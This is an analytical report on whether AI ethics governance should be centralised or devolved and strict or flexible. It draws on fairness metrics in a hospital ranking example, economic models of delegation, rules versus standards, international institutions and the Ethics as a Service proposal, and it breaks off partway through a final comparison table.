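# Centralised and devolved governance of AI ethics: strictness, flexibility and the arrangements in between

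## What is centralised or devolved, and what strict and flexible mean

The governance of AI ethics means the arrangements by which people decide what an ethical principle requires of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, check whether the system meets it, and answer for the result. *Ethics as a Service* (Morley, Elhalal and colleagues, 2021) cites an inventory by the research group AlgorithmWatch that held more than 160 sets of AI ethics guidelines by 2020. Most of them can be reduced to five ideas: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy, justice, and making systems intelligible and someone accountable for them. The documents mostly do not specify who decides what a principle such as justice requires of a particular piece of software.

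Centralised governance gives decisions about AI ethics to one body, whose decisions bind many organisations or many units of one organisation. Devolved governance leaves those decisions to the organisations or units that build or use the system. People who favour centralisation usually want accountability, a duty to explain a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. People who favour devolution usually want adaptability, the ability to fit requirements to a context and revise them as technology or knowledge changes. The main dispute is whether any arrangement can deliver both.

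### A hospital and its ranking system

Suppose a hospital buys a system that ranks patients for an extra-care programme with limited places. The hospital wants the ranking to be fair, but "fair" can mean several things. *Fairness in Healthcare Processes* (Andreswari, 2026) describes three meanings in emergency triage: treating the most urgent patients first, treating patients in order of arrival, or holding a lottery among patients in similar condition. The hospital could also aim for the greatest total benefit, but *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that this aim can conflict with an equitable spread of care across groups of patients.

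Defining fairness statistically still leaves a choice between definitions. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) separates individual fairness, on which similar patients should get similar predictions, from group fairness, which compares results across demographic groups. Group fairness itself has competing versions. For illustration, suppose there are two groups of 100 patients, and 50 in group A and 20 in group B need the extra care. In both groups the system flags 80% of the patients in need and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. These equal error rates meet the standard statisticians call separation. But the system flags 40 patients rightly and 5 wrongly in group A, and 16 rightly and 8 wrongly in group B, so a flag is right 89% of the time in group A and 67% of the time in group B. This violates sufficiency, the standard that a given result should mean the same thing whichever group the patient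 belongs to. No adjustment can fully satisfy both standards as long as the groups differ in need and the system makes mistakes. *Towards Fair Predictions* prefers separation for clinical use, which is defensible, but someone still has to make that choice for the hospital.

Often somebody has already settled a question of fairness before a hospital starts using an algorithm. *Towards Fair Predictions* cites a 2019 finding by Obermeyer and colleagues about a widely used algorithm that treated the cost of a patient's care as a measure of the patient's need. It systematically underestimated the risk for African Americans. Whoever chose to predict cost made a decision about fairness, perhaps without noticing, and the hospital may not notice either. Hospitals generally don't develop the tools they use and may not know what data the developers worked with, according to *HHS Applies Discrimination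 Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools*, a summary of a federal rule by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

### Seven tasks

Deciding what is fair involves several tasks, which different bodies can carry out. Most of the tasks below come from Morley and colleagues and are applied here to the hospital.

1. Writing the principles. Somebody commits the hospital to fairness in the first place, whether in its own code, a professional body's or a statute.
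2. Defining them in context. Somebody decides that "fair", for this programme, means equal error rates across racial groups, say, and not order of arrival.
3. Choosing tools. These are the checklists, question sets and software that turn the definition into practice, such as a program that looks for bias in data.
4. Reviewing the system. Morley and colleagues want this done at three points, to find out whether this is the right system to build, whether the developers are building it in the right way, and whether it still works properly in use.
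5. Auditing the process. An audit is a structured check of conduct or a system against stated norms. In this task the auditor looks at conduct, and asks whether the staff actually did the defining, choosing and reviewing.
6. Stopping a project. Somebody can refuse to buy the system, or can switch it off.
7. Revising the rules. Patients and evidence change, and somebody has to reopen the principles and definitions when they do.

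A legislature might write the principle, a hospital define it, a vendor choose the tools and an outside firm carry out the audit. Readers learn little from calling such an arrangement "centralised" or "devolved" until they know who does each task. The power to stop a project is especially important, because a company can ignore a board that reviews and audits but cannot stop anything. Morley and colleagues propose splitting the work between a company and an outside board, but they leave open who should be responsible for halting a harmful system.

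### Strict and flexible

A requirement is strict if it leaves the people who apply it little room for interpretation, as "Do not use race as an input" does, and flexible if it leaves them a lot, as "Treat patients fairly" does.

The terms "strict" and "flexible" come from an argument about machines rather than organisations. In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* (2018), the philosopher Marcus Arvan asked how programmers could give an AI moral principles and found a trilemma, in which all three options go wrong.

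Programmers could fix the meaning of every term. For example, they might turn Kant's principle that one must never use a person merely as a means into a ban on initiating physical force against anyone. Almost nobody accepts that ban without exceptions, because it would forbid pulling someone off an unsafe bridge. Arvan argues that adding exceptions would not solve the problem, since people also disagree about which ones to include.

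Programmers could instead let the machine choose among interpretations, as people do, but people abuse that freedom. Arvan imagines someone who watches an enemy drown and reasons that he did not kill anyone because he merely did not help, and that the enemy had no right to his help. A tighter definition of "kill" would close this loophole but bring back the trouble with fixed meanings.

The remaining option is to have the machine learn what moral terms mean from human behaviour. It would then probably copy human failings and perhaps magnify them.

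Morley and colleagues apply the first half of this argument to the guidance that people receive. They conclude that almost all the existing tools for putting AI principles into practice are either too flexible or too strict. They leave out learning from behaviour, which is reasonable in an article about guidelines, but the omission matters for the hospital. A ranking system that predicts need from past spending has learned from what the health service used to do, so its results can be unfair even if no one has interpreted a principle, strictly or flexibly.

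Flexibility also fails for a different reason in organisations than in machines. Arvan's machine might reach a bad interpretation through ordinary reasoning, whereas a vendor or a hospital has a financial stake in the interpretation.

### How each one fails

Loose requirements let an organisation carry on as before and call the result ethical. Morley and colleagues name five risks of unclear guidance, drawing on earlier work by Luciano Floridi, a philosopher and one of the article's authors:

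- Ethics washing is making an organisation look more ethical than its conduct is.
- Ethics shopping is picking, from the many principles on offer, the ones that justify what the organisation already does.
- Ethics dumping is moving research to places with weaker rules, and bringing home results that it would have been wrong to produce there.
- Ethics shirking is doing less ethical work wherever the organisation believes that such work brings it less in return.
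- Ethics lobbying is using voluntary ethics to delay, weaken or replace legislation.

Washing and shopping are the typical failures of flexible requirements, and they combine easily. The vendor of the hospital's system could truthfully advertise its equal error rates and never mention that a third of its flags in group B are wrong. A critic can call this washing without proving a bad motive. In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) define ethics washing as signalling a commitment to ethics without acting in ways that sufficiently match the signal. They define it by behaviour because outsiders can observe conduct. Under this definition, a company that behaves badly but never claims to be ethical is not washing.

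Strict requirements fail differently. An example would be a regulator making equal error rates the only test of fairness for every ranking system. Morley and colleagues raise two main objections to rules of this kind. First, the rules do not account for context. The same system has different ethical implications in a hospital and in a school, and what people find acceptable varies between Europe and Asia and changes over time. Second, people sometimes disagree about the right way to apply a principle. A single rule then imposes one side's answer, and which answer it imposes depends on whose views the rule-makers collected.

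These objections call for different remedies. Better information about local conditions would help a regulator take account of context, but it would not resolve a disagreement between two hospital boards that have the same facts and differ on whether urgency should outweigh equal treatment. Neither objection is decisive against uniform rules, which can be worth having even if they fit some cases badly, where local judgement is biased or badly coordinated.

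Strictness does not guarantee protection against ethics washing either. Morley and colleagues complain that developers often treat ethics tools as a one-off test to complete and forget. A hospital whose AI system has passed a mandatory test once can advertise the pass for years, even as its patients and the system's errors change.

### Who decides, and how tightly

Governance is centralised or devolved according to who decides, and strict or flexible according to how much discretion its requirements leave. Real arrangements exist in all four combinations, including central authorities that set flexible requirements and devolved arrangements with strict ones.

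| | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Central authority | US transplant network's ban on race-based kidney formulas | US federal rule on discrimination through decision tools |
| Devolved responsibility | Health systems' own adoption of a race-free kidney formula | Google's AI Principles and its 2019 advisory council |

Both strict examples come from kidney medicine. Doctors use a formula to estimate how fast a patient's kidneys clear a waste product from the blood, and the estimate helps to determine when the patient can start to build up waiting time for a transplant. The formula is simple arithmetic, not AI, but it does much the same job as the hospital's ranking system. Some versions included a modifier for Black patients, which made their kidneys look healthier than they were and could delay the start of their waiting time. In June 2022 the board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation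 Network (OPTN), which sets US transplant policy, voted unanimously to end the use of the modifier. OPTN (2022) announced that every transplant hospital had to use a race-neutral calculation from 27 July. From January 2023, kidney programmes also had to correct the waiting times of Black candidates whom the older calculation had set back. OPTN's notice of the change explained that some hospitals had used formulas with the modifier before the vote, an option the new rule removed for all hospitals.

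The network's rule covers only transplant policy. For other care, health systems have decided for themselves to make the same switch. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) introduces a panel of clinicians from San Francisco, Washington State and Chicago who describe how their institutions took up the race-free equation of 2021, and notes that adoption across health systems has been uneven. A doctor whose own hospital chose the equation has no more room to interpret it than a doctor at a transplant centre. But when each institution chooses, a patient's estimate can depend on where she goes for care. Pharmacy organisations cannot order a nationwide switch for decisions about medication, but they were still calling for one in June 2026, according to the National Kidney Foundation (2026), which joined the call.

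The federal rule on decision tools is central and flexible. It binds health programmes that receive federal money, and the Office for Civil Rights in the US health department enforces it. The text in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, forbids discrimination through "patient care decision support tools" on grounds of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Hospitals must make "reasonable efforts" both to find the tools that use any of these characteristics as an input and to reduce the risk of discrimination each poses. The section sets no formula or fairness measure, so each hospital works out for itself what is reasonable. The duty to search for risky tools might not reach an algorithm that ranks patients by past cost, the case that did most to raise the alarm, because past cost is not a measure of race. The general ban would still cover the algorithm's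 use. A federal court struck down other parts of the same 2024 regulation in October 2025, but the section on decision tools is not on the list of voided provisions that the Federal Register (2026) published in June, and the rest of the regulation remains in force.

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, announced in March 2019, belongs in the last cell. Google had written its own AI Principles, and the council was to advise on hard cases such as facial recognition. Biddle and colleagues report that its members were unpaid outsiders who would meet four times a year, and that Google's research teams were free to ignore their recommendations. The teams would therefore have kept every decision, whoever sat on the council. Google dissolved it after nine days, amid criticism of its membership.

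### The same words, used in opposite ways

In public administration, the centre is usually the strict party. A national body issues a rule, as the transplant network did, and local bodies ask for more room. Morley and colleagues use the words almost the other way round. They call governance "centralised" when a company's own staff write the principles, set the process and carry out the audit, which they consider too flexible. They call it "devolved" when a third party dictates the principles and the process and then checks the result, which they consider too strict. These labels reflect the company's point of view, since it keeps every task in the first arrangement and gives them all away in the second. A regulator would call the first arrangement devolved.

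Their usage also links where a decision is made to how strict it is. Google's council shows why this is risky, since its members came from outside the company, yet nothing about it was strict.

The rest of this report uses "central" and "devolved" as defined at the start. Both terms are relative, so a hospital group's head office is a central authority for its clinics, while a government that leaves decisions to the group is devolving responsibility to it. This report replaces Morley and colleagues' term "centralised" with "in-house responsibility" and their term "devolved" with "outside responsibility".

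## When a uniform rule does better than local judgement

A uniform rule treats different places as if they were the same. A central authority can justify the harm this does only if local judgement would do more harm. Most of the theory on this question comes from economists who were thinking about town budgets, company divisions and courts, so it needs some adjustment before it applies to AI.

### Oates's decentralisation theorem

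In 1972 the economist Wallace Oates published his decentralisation theorem. Suppose a country has to decide how much each town will get of a public service such as street cleaning, and the towns want different amounts. Oates showed that giving each town the amount that suits it is at least as good as giving every town the same amount, and usually better. Any town best suited by the uniform amount can still have it, and every other town does better with a different amount.

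The theorem holds only under certain conditions. The towns' needs must differ, or a uniform service would suit them all. One town's choice must have no effect on people elsewhere (economists call such effects spillovers). The central government must be unable to vary the service from town to town, or it could copy what each town would have chosen. And central provision must not be cheaper than local provision.

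Kidneys work the same way from one city to another, so local needs hardly differ in estimating kidney function, and the US transplant network lost little by banning race-based formulas nationwide. Hospitals differ much more in which patients an extra-care programme should serve first.

AI usually violates the condition about spillovers. Oates was thinking of local governments, whose residents both pay for a service and live with it. When responsibility for AI devolves to a company, the people harmed are often outsiders. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) describes a 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a dark road. The car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but never consistently classified her as a cyclist, a pedestrian or something else. She had no say in how much night-time testing the company did. Harm also spreads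 when many organisations use the same product, as they did with the algorithm that predicted cost instead of need.

Spillovers are a reason to consider central control, but not a conclusive one. *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”*, an economics paper, finds that larger spillovers can narrow the gap between central and local provision. This happens when towns would spend more on a service than a central government would, because larger spillovers let each town's residents benefit more from what neighbouring towns provide. Similarly, if a large hospital thoroughly tested an AI product and published the results, smaller hospitals could benefit without a regulator's involvement.

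A central authority probably does not have to act uniformly either, since a regulator could write one requirement for triage and another for recruitment. Thirty years after the theorem, Oates (2002) wrote in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism* that the real issue could not simply be centralisation against decentralisation. A regulator usually cannot tailor its requirements more finely because it does not know what each hospital or company needs, and the people who could tell it have a stake in the answer.

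### Knowledge and bias

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, examined whether a manager should consult a better-informed subordinate and then decide, or delegate the decision. A subordinate who wants something slightly different has a reason to shade the answer. The manager expects this and discounts what she hears, so some of the subordinate's knowledge does not inform the decision. If she delegates, the decision reflects everything the subordinate knows, along with the subordinate's bias. Dessein found that she should delegate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty about the circumstances.

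To justify taking decisions away from hospitals, a regulator would have to show both that the hospitals are biased and that the bias is large compared with the differences between hospitals that the regulator cannot see.

Dessein also looked at arrangements in between. Sometimes the manager does best by giving the decision to an intermediary, but keeping a veto typically leaves her worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. One reason is that a subordinate who expects vetoes may tailor proposals to survive them, so the proposals carry less information. The exception for extreme conflicts probably covers the cases that worry people most, which would reconcile this result with the earlier point that a company can ignore a board that cannot stop anything. For example, a vendor whose income depends on selling a harmful system has an extreme conflict of interest with the patients, and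 a veto over that vendor can be worth the loss of information.

Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, added a second reason for central control, the need to keep decisions consistent with one another. They modelled a company with two divisions. Each division's manager knows the decision that would suit local conditions, θ₁ in one division and θ₂ in the other. If the actual decisions are d₁ and d₂, the company loses

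(d₁ − θ₁)² + (d₂ − θ₂)² + 2δ(d₁ − d₂)².

The first two terms measure the loss from fitting local conditions badly, and the last measures the loss from poor coordination. δ is how much coordination matters, and λ is a manager's bias towards their own division. A manager with a λ of ½ cares equally about both divisions, and one with a λ of 1 cares only about their own.

Alonso and colleagues proved that a company does better by having headquarters decide only when the managers' bias (λ) and the need for coordination (δ) are both large enough. If λ is above ½ but below 17/28, or about 0.61, the company does better by leaving the decisions to the managers, however large δ is.

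The explanation is that the need for coordination affects how honestly the managers share information. They always tell headquarters more than they tell each other, because headquarters cares about the whole company. But as coordination becomes more important, headquarters pushes both decisions towards a compromise. Each manager then exaggerates to pull the compromise their way, so headquarters learns less. The managers become more honest with each other, since a mismatch hurts them both. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors for many years, relied on something like this when he set up a committee in 1923 where engineers from different divisions could exchange information, while leaving authority with the division managers.

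For AI ethics, the model suggests devolving decisions among organisations that share a budget or a mission, such as the clinics of one hospital group, even if they need to act consistently. It gives much less support to devolving them among competing vendors. Transplants are a good candidate for central control. Hospitals share a supply of organs, so a patient's chances depend on how other hospitals calculate waiting time, and each hospital has some reason to favour its own patients. Two hospitals with separate extra-care programmes, however, can define fairness differently without either programme failing. Patients might still object to the inconsistency, and a regulator would then have to decide how much weight to give the objection.

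Both models make assumptions that favour one side or the other. In the Alonso model, headquarters wants what is best for the whole company, whereas a real regulator may be biased. The models also assume that the local party always knows more. This is plausible for facts about patients or software but less so for ethics, because a team can know its own system thoroughly without knowing how to weigh one principle against another. Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, criticise US Department of Defense guidance for leaving complex ethical assessments to practitioners who may lack the expertise to make them. In one set of questions, the department's Defense Innovation Unit asks teams whether they have clearly defined their tasks but gives no criteria for a good answer.

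### Rules and standards

Even an unbiased and well-informed regulator has to choose how much to settle in advance. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) treated this as a question of cost. He defined a rule as a requirement whose content is set before anyone acts, and a standard as one whose content is set afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive carefully is a standard. The distinction is close to the one between strict and flexible requirements.

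Rules typically cost more to create, since somebody has to work out the right content beforehand. Standards cost more to use, because everyone who has to comply, and every court or inspector who has to judge them, must work out what the standard means. Write D for the cost of drafting a requirement, A for the cost of applying it in one case, and n for the number of cases, with the subscripts r and s for a rule and a standard. A rule is cheaper overall when

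Dᵣ + nAᵣ < Dₛ + nAₛ,

which is the same as

n > (Dᵣ − Dₛ) / (Aₛ − Aᵣ).

If a rule costs $600,000 more to draft, say, and saves $2,000 each time someone applies it, it pays for itself after 300 cases.

A hospital that decides once what "fair" means for its ranking system has dealt with one case, even if the system then ranks 10,000 patients. The enormous number of decisions AI makes is therefore a weaker argument for rules than it may seem. Rapid technological change also weakens the argument, because a rule may go out of date before its benefits justify the effort of making it. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, recalls that EU policymakers had worked on AI for years when generative AI became popular in late 2022, and then had to adapt their approach in a hurry. By this reasoning, rules suit problems that many organisations face in the same form for a long time.

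Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to comply with a requirement if they can easily find out what it is. A small clinic without lawyers may comply with a clear rule but misread a standard. He separated the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex requirements, since a rule can contain many distinctions, as tax law does. This weakens the objection by Morley and colleagues that strict requirements ignore context, because a regulator could spend more on drafting and write different rules for hospitals and schools. It does not answer their other objection, that people disagree about what the right rule is.

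### A worked example

The following example and its numbers were invented for this report. Two organisations use AI to make decisions about people, and their staff review some of those decisions. Because the organisations serve different people, one should review 40% of its decisions and the other 80%. A central authority knows both figures but not which organisation each applies to. The loss is the squared difference, in percentage points, between the actual and ideal review rates, averaged over the two organisations. Squaring makes one large error count for more than several small errors that add up to the same amount.

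A uniform rule of 60% is 20 points from the ideal in both organisations, so the loss is 400. If the authority lets the organisations decide, each falls b points short of its ideal because review costs money, and the loss is b². The authority could also set a floor, a central minimum that local bodies may exceed. A floor of 40% keeps the first organisation at its ideal, but the second still falls b points short, so the average loss is half of b².

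| Bias (b) | Uniform 60% | Local choice | Floor of 40% | Local choice with an audit that halves the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 100 | 50 | 25 + cost of audit |
| 20 | 400 | 400 | 200 | 100 + cost of audit |
| 30 | 400 | 900 | 450 | 225 + cost of audit |

With a bias of 10 or 20, the floor does better than both the uniform rule and unchecked local choice. With a bias of 30, the uniform rule does slightly better than the floor. Local choice and the uniform rule tie at a bias of 20, which is also how far each organisation's need lies from the average. Dessein makes the same comparison, between the size of the bias and the size of the differences that the authority cannot see.

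The floor doesn't help the people who need review most. At a bias of 30, the organisation that should review 80% of its decisions reviews 50%, so a 40% floor doesn't affect it. If the authority raised the floor to 60%, both organisations would review exactly 60%, and the loss would be 400, the same as under the uniform rule. No uniform rule in this example can beat a floor set at the same level, because both organisations err by reviewing too little and a ban on reviewing more would help nobody. Choosing strict uniformity over a high floor therefore requires another reason, such as a need for coordination. For instance, a hospital can only follow a formula for kidney function or use a different one, because a formula is not a minimum that it could exceed.

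More general theory offers some support for floors. *Tobin Meets Oates*, a paper on public spending, considers people who care whether everyone in the country gets a decent level of a service. For a relevant range of such preferences, a central minimum that local governments may top up was more efficient than any other system the paper analysed. Legislators have found floors attractive too, but often fight over whether local laws may go further.

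An audit is meant to reduce the bias itself. At a bias of 30, an audit that halves the bias leaves each organisation 15 points short, for a loss of 225 plus the cost of the audit. That is better than the uniform rule if the audit costs less than 175 in the same units. Combining the audit with the 40% floor reduces the loss to 112.5 plus the cost. Halving the bias always removes three quarters of the loss from local choice, a reduction of 75 at a bias of 10 and 675 at a bias of 30, so audits are most valuable where organisations are most biased. A real audit might not halve the bias, especially if the organisation pays its own auditor.

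The example leaves out several things that could change the ranking. It ignores learning, although two organisations that review at different rates produce evidence about what works that they would not produce by following the same rule. It also assumes that the authority is honest. If industry lobbyists got the uniform rule lowered to 50%, its loss would rise from 400 to 500.

The most serious omission is disagreement about what people are owed. The figures of 40% and 80% are facts in the example, but in practice an organisation that reviews less than a regulator would like may just have a different view, and calling that view "bias" assumes that the regulator is right.

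The authority could also ask each organisation what it needs, then impose either 40% or 80%. At a bias of 10, an organisation that ought to review 80% wants to review 70%, so it prefers 80% to 40% and tells the truth. At a bias of 30, the same organisation wants to review 50%, so it claims to need only 40%. Asking works for small biases here because there are only two possible answers. With a range of possible needs, even a slightly biased organisation gains by understating its need a little, and Dessein's argument for delegation applies again.

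### One international body or many

A central authority over countries would have to be an international organisation that states agree to obey. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) weighed six considerations in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looking for lessons in the history of other international arrangements. Trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization, while environmental policy is spread over many separate treaties.

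One reason to prefer a central body is that it can have more political power. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided even discussing trade measures for fear of conflicting with the rules of the WTO, the central body for trade. Environmental policy has no comparable authority, and its treaties have sometimes worked against each other. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons as substitutes for the chemicals that damaged it. Hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases, and the parties took decades to agree on an amendment to deal with them.

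Efficiency and participation are also reasons to centralise governance. Hundreds of environmental agreements overlap, each with its own meetings, reports and staff. Rich states can keep up with them more easily than poor states or civil society groups can. AI bodies that work separately have to compete for the same scarce technical experts.

Centralised governance can be slow to set up and brittle afterwards. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In trade, 19 countries took eight months in 1947 to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, whereas the round that began in 1986 took 91 months to get 125 parties to agree on a 38% cut. The difference may be due more to the number of parties than to centralisation, but a global AI body would also have many parties. Once it exists, a central body may adapt badly, and it gives lobbyists a single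 target. Cihon and colleagues mention undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. They add that having many small bodies isn't safe either, because powerful interests can afford to send people to all of them.

It is hard for an agreement to attract many members and also make strict demands of them. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change settled for pledges and reviews with few legal obligations so that the US president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States later left anyway. The problem may be worse for AI, since the states that lead in the technology have the most to lose from strict rules.

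Forum shopping, in which states or companies choose the organisation that suits them, can help or harm. Rich countries moved the issue of intellectual property in trade from the UN's trade and development body to a specialised agency and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners against landmines also changed forums, which led to the Ottawa Treaty banning the weapons.

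A single body can avoid contradictory mandates, but separate bodies sometimes align without anyone in charge. The WTO, for example, grew over decades out of an earlier general agreement and many regional and sectoral trade treaties.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that the design of a central body matters more than whether one exists, and that a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation because it would be hard to replace. They recommend watching whether the existing bodies contradict each other, cooperate, and fill the gaps. The evidence hardly supports a bolder conclusion. As they point out, the WTO had the backing of the United States, so its strength may reflect American power as much as its centralised structure. The economic models are also of limited help. The spillovers and conflicts of interest between states are both large, which would favour headquarters in the Alonso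 model, but unlike states, a company's divisions cannot refuse to join.

International governance of AI is still divided. A panel that Canada and France proposed in 2018 became the Global Partnership on AI in 2020 and later merged with the AI work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich countries. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can issue binding rules.

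### Polycentric governance

Some scholars think such a patchwork is an advantage. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, argued for "polycentric" governance, in which many bodies make decisions at different scales. As Cihon and colleagues summarise the case, cities, states and industries can act before the whole world agrees, try different policies and learn from one another. On this view, a patchwork may also be more creative and more legitimate than a system with one coordinator.

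The main objection to polycentric governance is that nothing guarantees learning or coordination. Cihon and colleagues compare the polycentric view to faith in the invisible hand of a market, and doubt that the market for AI governance is free. A few states and companies hold most of the computing power and expertise, so they can decide which forums matter. Learning from experiments also requires comparable results. If ten hospitals try ten approaches to fairness and each measures success in its own way, no one can tell which approach worked. Even a polycentric system may therefore need a body to set common measures, although that is a much smaller job than dictating policy.

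### Rules about management

Another alternative is to keep a central authority but change what it demands. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* examines rules that require companies to plan how they will achieve a public goal but let them choose the means. These rules are strict about the planning process while allowing flexibility in the result. A food factory, for example, might have to identify where contamination could occur and set up its own controls.

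Coglianese and Crum want regulators to make companies document what an AI system is for, identify how it could fail and whom it could harm, put safeguards in place, and keep checking and revising them. Riskier systems and those with a bad record would face stricter requirements, and in the strictest cases a regulator would have to approve the company's plan. They suggest that an outside review of such a plan might have led to more night-time testing before the crash in Arizona.

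Coglianese and Crum argue against fixed rules because AI is too varied and changes too fast for a regulator to know what to prescribe. A ban on racial variables would not end discrimination, because a model can pick up the same patterns from postcodes. It could even make discrimination worse by preventing developers from checking for bias. Still, they accept fixed requirements where both the danger and the remedy are clear. An AI-assisted braking system should pass the same test as any other brakes, and a regulator might require a chatbot to respond to requests for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis line. Kaplow's inequality also favours a rule in cases like these.

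Evidence from other fields suggests that management rules can work. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found less toxic air pollution in US states that required companies to plan how to prevent it, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food producers had to adopt safety plans. They acknowledge the main objection, that companies may "go through the motions" and produce the paperwork without changing anything. To address this, they propose that regulators or third parties audit companies, with enough access to information to judge how each company trained and runs its system.

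That answer depends heavily on the auditors. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017) describes how Volkswagen evaded US limits on nitrogen oxide emissions for seven years. Those limits were performance standards, which fix a result and leave the method open, rather than management-based regulation. But the case is still a warning about flexibility in general, because the evasion lasted that long even though the pollutant was measurable.

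Fairness is harder to audit than pollution or food poisoning, which everybody agrees should be reduced. A hospital could follow every step of a required plan and still choose a definition of fairness that its patients reject. An auditor could confirm that the hospital had taken care over the choice, but someone else would have to judge the definition itself.

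## Ethics as a Service: splitting responsibility between a company and an outside board

Somebody has to write the ethical code that requires fairness, judge whether a company's definition of fairness is acceptable, and act if it isn't. Morley and colleagues propose dividing these jobs between the company's staff and an independent board, an arrangement they call Ethics as a Service. They reach this proposal mostly by elimination, arguing that principles, tools, outside audits and internal audits each fail alone, so several parties have to share the responsibility.

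### Principles and tools

Morley and colleagues think the common complaint that AI principles are too vague to help an engineer rests on a misunderstanding of what principles are for. A country's constitution does not include rules for regulating medical appliances, and people do not consider that a flaw. Principles need something more detailed beneath them, and the obvious candidates are tools that translate them into technical decisions.

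The main example comes from Digital Catapult, a British innovation centre that supports technology start-ups. Its ethics framework has four levels. The top level holds general principles such as justice. The second holds seven more concrete concepts, and the one for justice is to promote diversity, equality and inclusion. The third lists questions for each concept, such as whether the company has a process for finding out if its product could harm the rights of particular groups. The lowest level lists practical aids, such as software that looks for bias in data. Digital Catapult's *Ethics Framework* (2021) emphasises questions over principles because questions help developers see where a principle applies to their work. The approach draws partly on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people should settle norms through open discussion.

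Tools of this kind have several weaknesses. A company can pick the one whose idea of fairness suits it. If the developers also set the terms of the test, they learn only whether the system meets their own aims. Many tools detect problems without helping anyone fix them, so a developer may learn that a data set is biased but not what to do about it. The tools also do not establish who has to act on a bad result. *From What to How* (2019), an earlier review by some of the same researchers, catalogued many tools, but they later acknowledged that there was little evidence that using them makes AI systems easier to govern.

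Morley and colleagues respond by asking companies to follow a consistent procedure rather than reach a particular result. A company would justify its design decisions using principles agreed with the people its systems might affect. It would follow the same steps each time to turn those principles into technical standards, and arrange oversight before, during and after development. Two companies could follow the same steps and reach different definitions of fairness. Their approach is close to the management-based regulation that Coglianese and Crum favour, and it also needs somebody to check that companies do more than produce paperwork.

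### Audits from outside and from inside

The usual answer is an outside audit. By 2021 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, was developing a framework for auditing AI, and the accounting firm PwC had included ethical audits in its framework for responsible AI. Morley and colleagues expect any workable system to include outside audits, but they doubt that audits are enough.

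The audits tend to come late, after a company has put its system into use. By the time an auditor discovers that a hiring tool has been rejecting qualified women, those women have already missed out on the jobs. Auditors also typically look only at specific components and can miss the inputs that do the most harm. Their access is often poor, since trade secrets and data protection law can keep them from seeing code and data, and developers leave little documentation. They may also lack the expertise or computing power to test what they do see.

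An internal audit solves the problem of access. Morley and colleagues discuss a proposal by Raji and colleagues (2020) for a dedicated team of employees, separate from the developers, who would have full access to the data and would try to foresee harms. Software companies already review their own code in a similar way. Internal audits may also be better for the staff, who can lose the skill of noticing ethical problems and stop feeling responsible for them if outsiders handle all the ethics. But internal auditors have a conflict of interest because they work for the company they are judging, and companies have little incentive to scrutinise a technology that is making them money.

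This is a good argument against relying on either kind of audit as companies practised them in 2021, but it gives less support to sharing responsibility, because a law could require outside audits to start earlier and let auditors see more. Morley and colleagues themselves say that some audits may not be viable without new legislation. The conflict of interest would be harder to remove by law, because it can affect anyone who depends on the company for pay.

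### Adding up good actions and isolating bad ones

Morley and colleagues explain why sharing responsibility might work by using a theory from two papers by Floridi (2013 and 2016) about outcomes that many people produce together. As they apply this theory of distributed responsibility, a well-designed system adds up good actions until there are enough to make a difference. It also isolates bad actions, such as attempts at ethics washing, so that they never exceed what the system can tolerate.

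A developer who notices that a hiring tool marks applicants down for career breaks may change very little alone. But if a colleague measures the effect, a manager publishes the result, and a board recommends the same test to other companies, applicants elsewhere benefit too. A manager who wants to hide an unflattering result has to get past the staff who document the process and then the board.

This isolates bad actions better when the checks are independent. Suppose three people check the tool, and each would miss an attempt at ethics washing 30% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss it only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time. If all three rely on test data from the manager who is hiding something, they may well miss it together, and the figure could be as high as 30%. Adding people therefore helps much less if they have the same information or the same interests.

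Morley and colleagues move from the theory to an analogy without saying where the threshold for bad actions lies or showing that their division of tasks would keep ethics washing below it.

### The cloud-computing analogy

Companies can rent computing over the internet in different forms. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents servers and storage and controls everything that runs on them, which Morley and colleagues compare to in-house responsibility. With software as a service, such as web-based email, the provider runs everything, and the customer has few options to customise the software and may find it hard to leave. Morley and colleagues compare this to outside responsibility. With platform as a service, the provider supplies the operating system and storage, and customers build their own applications on top.

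Ethics as a Service follows the platform model. The board supplies the shared foundations, and the company's staff build on them. People also use the term "ethics as a service" for auditing customers' AI for ethical integrity, which Google and other large firms have claimed they can do. Morley and colleagues distance themselves from these firms.

The table below follows the comparison in Morley and colleagues, except that the last row is an addition.

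| Task | In-house responsibility | Ethics as a Service | Outside responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the ethical code | Staff | Board | Third party |
| Setting the procedure for applying it | Staff | Board | Third party |
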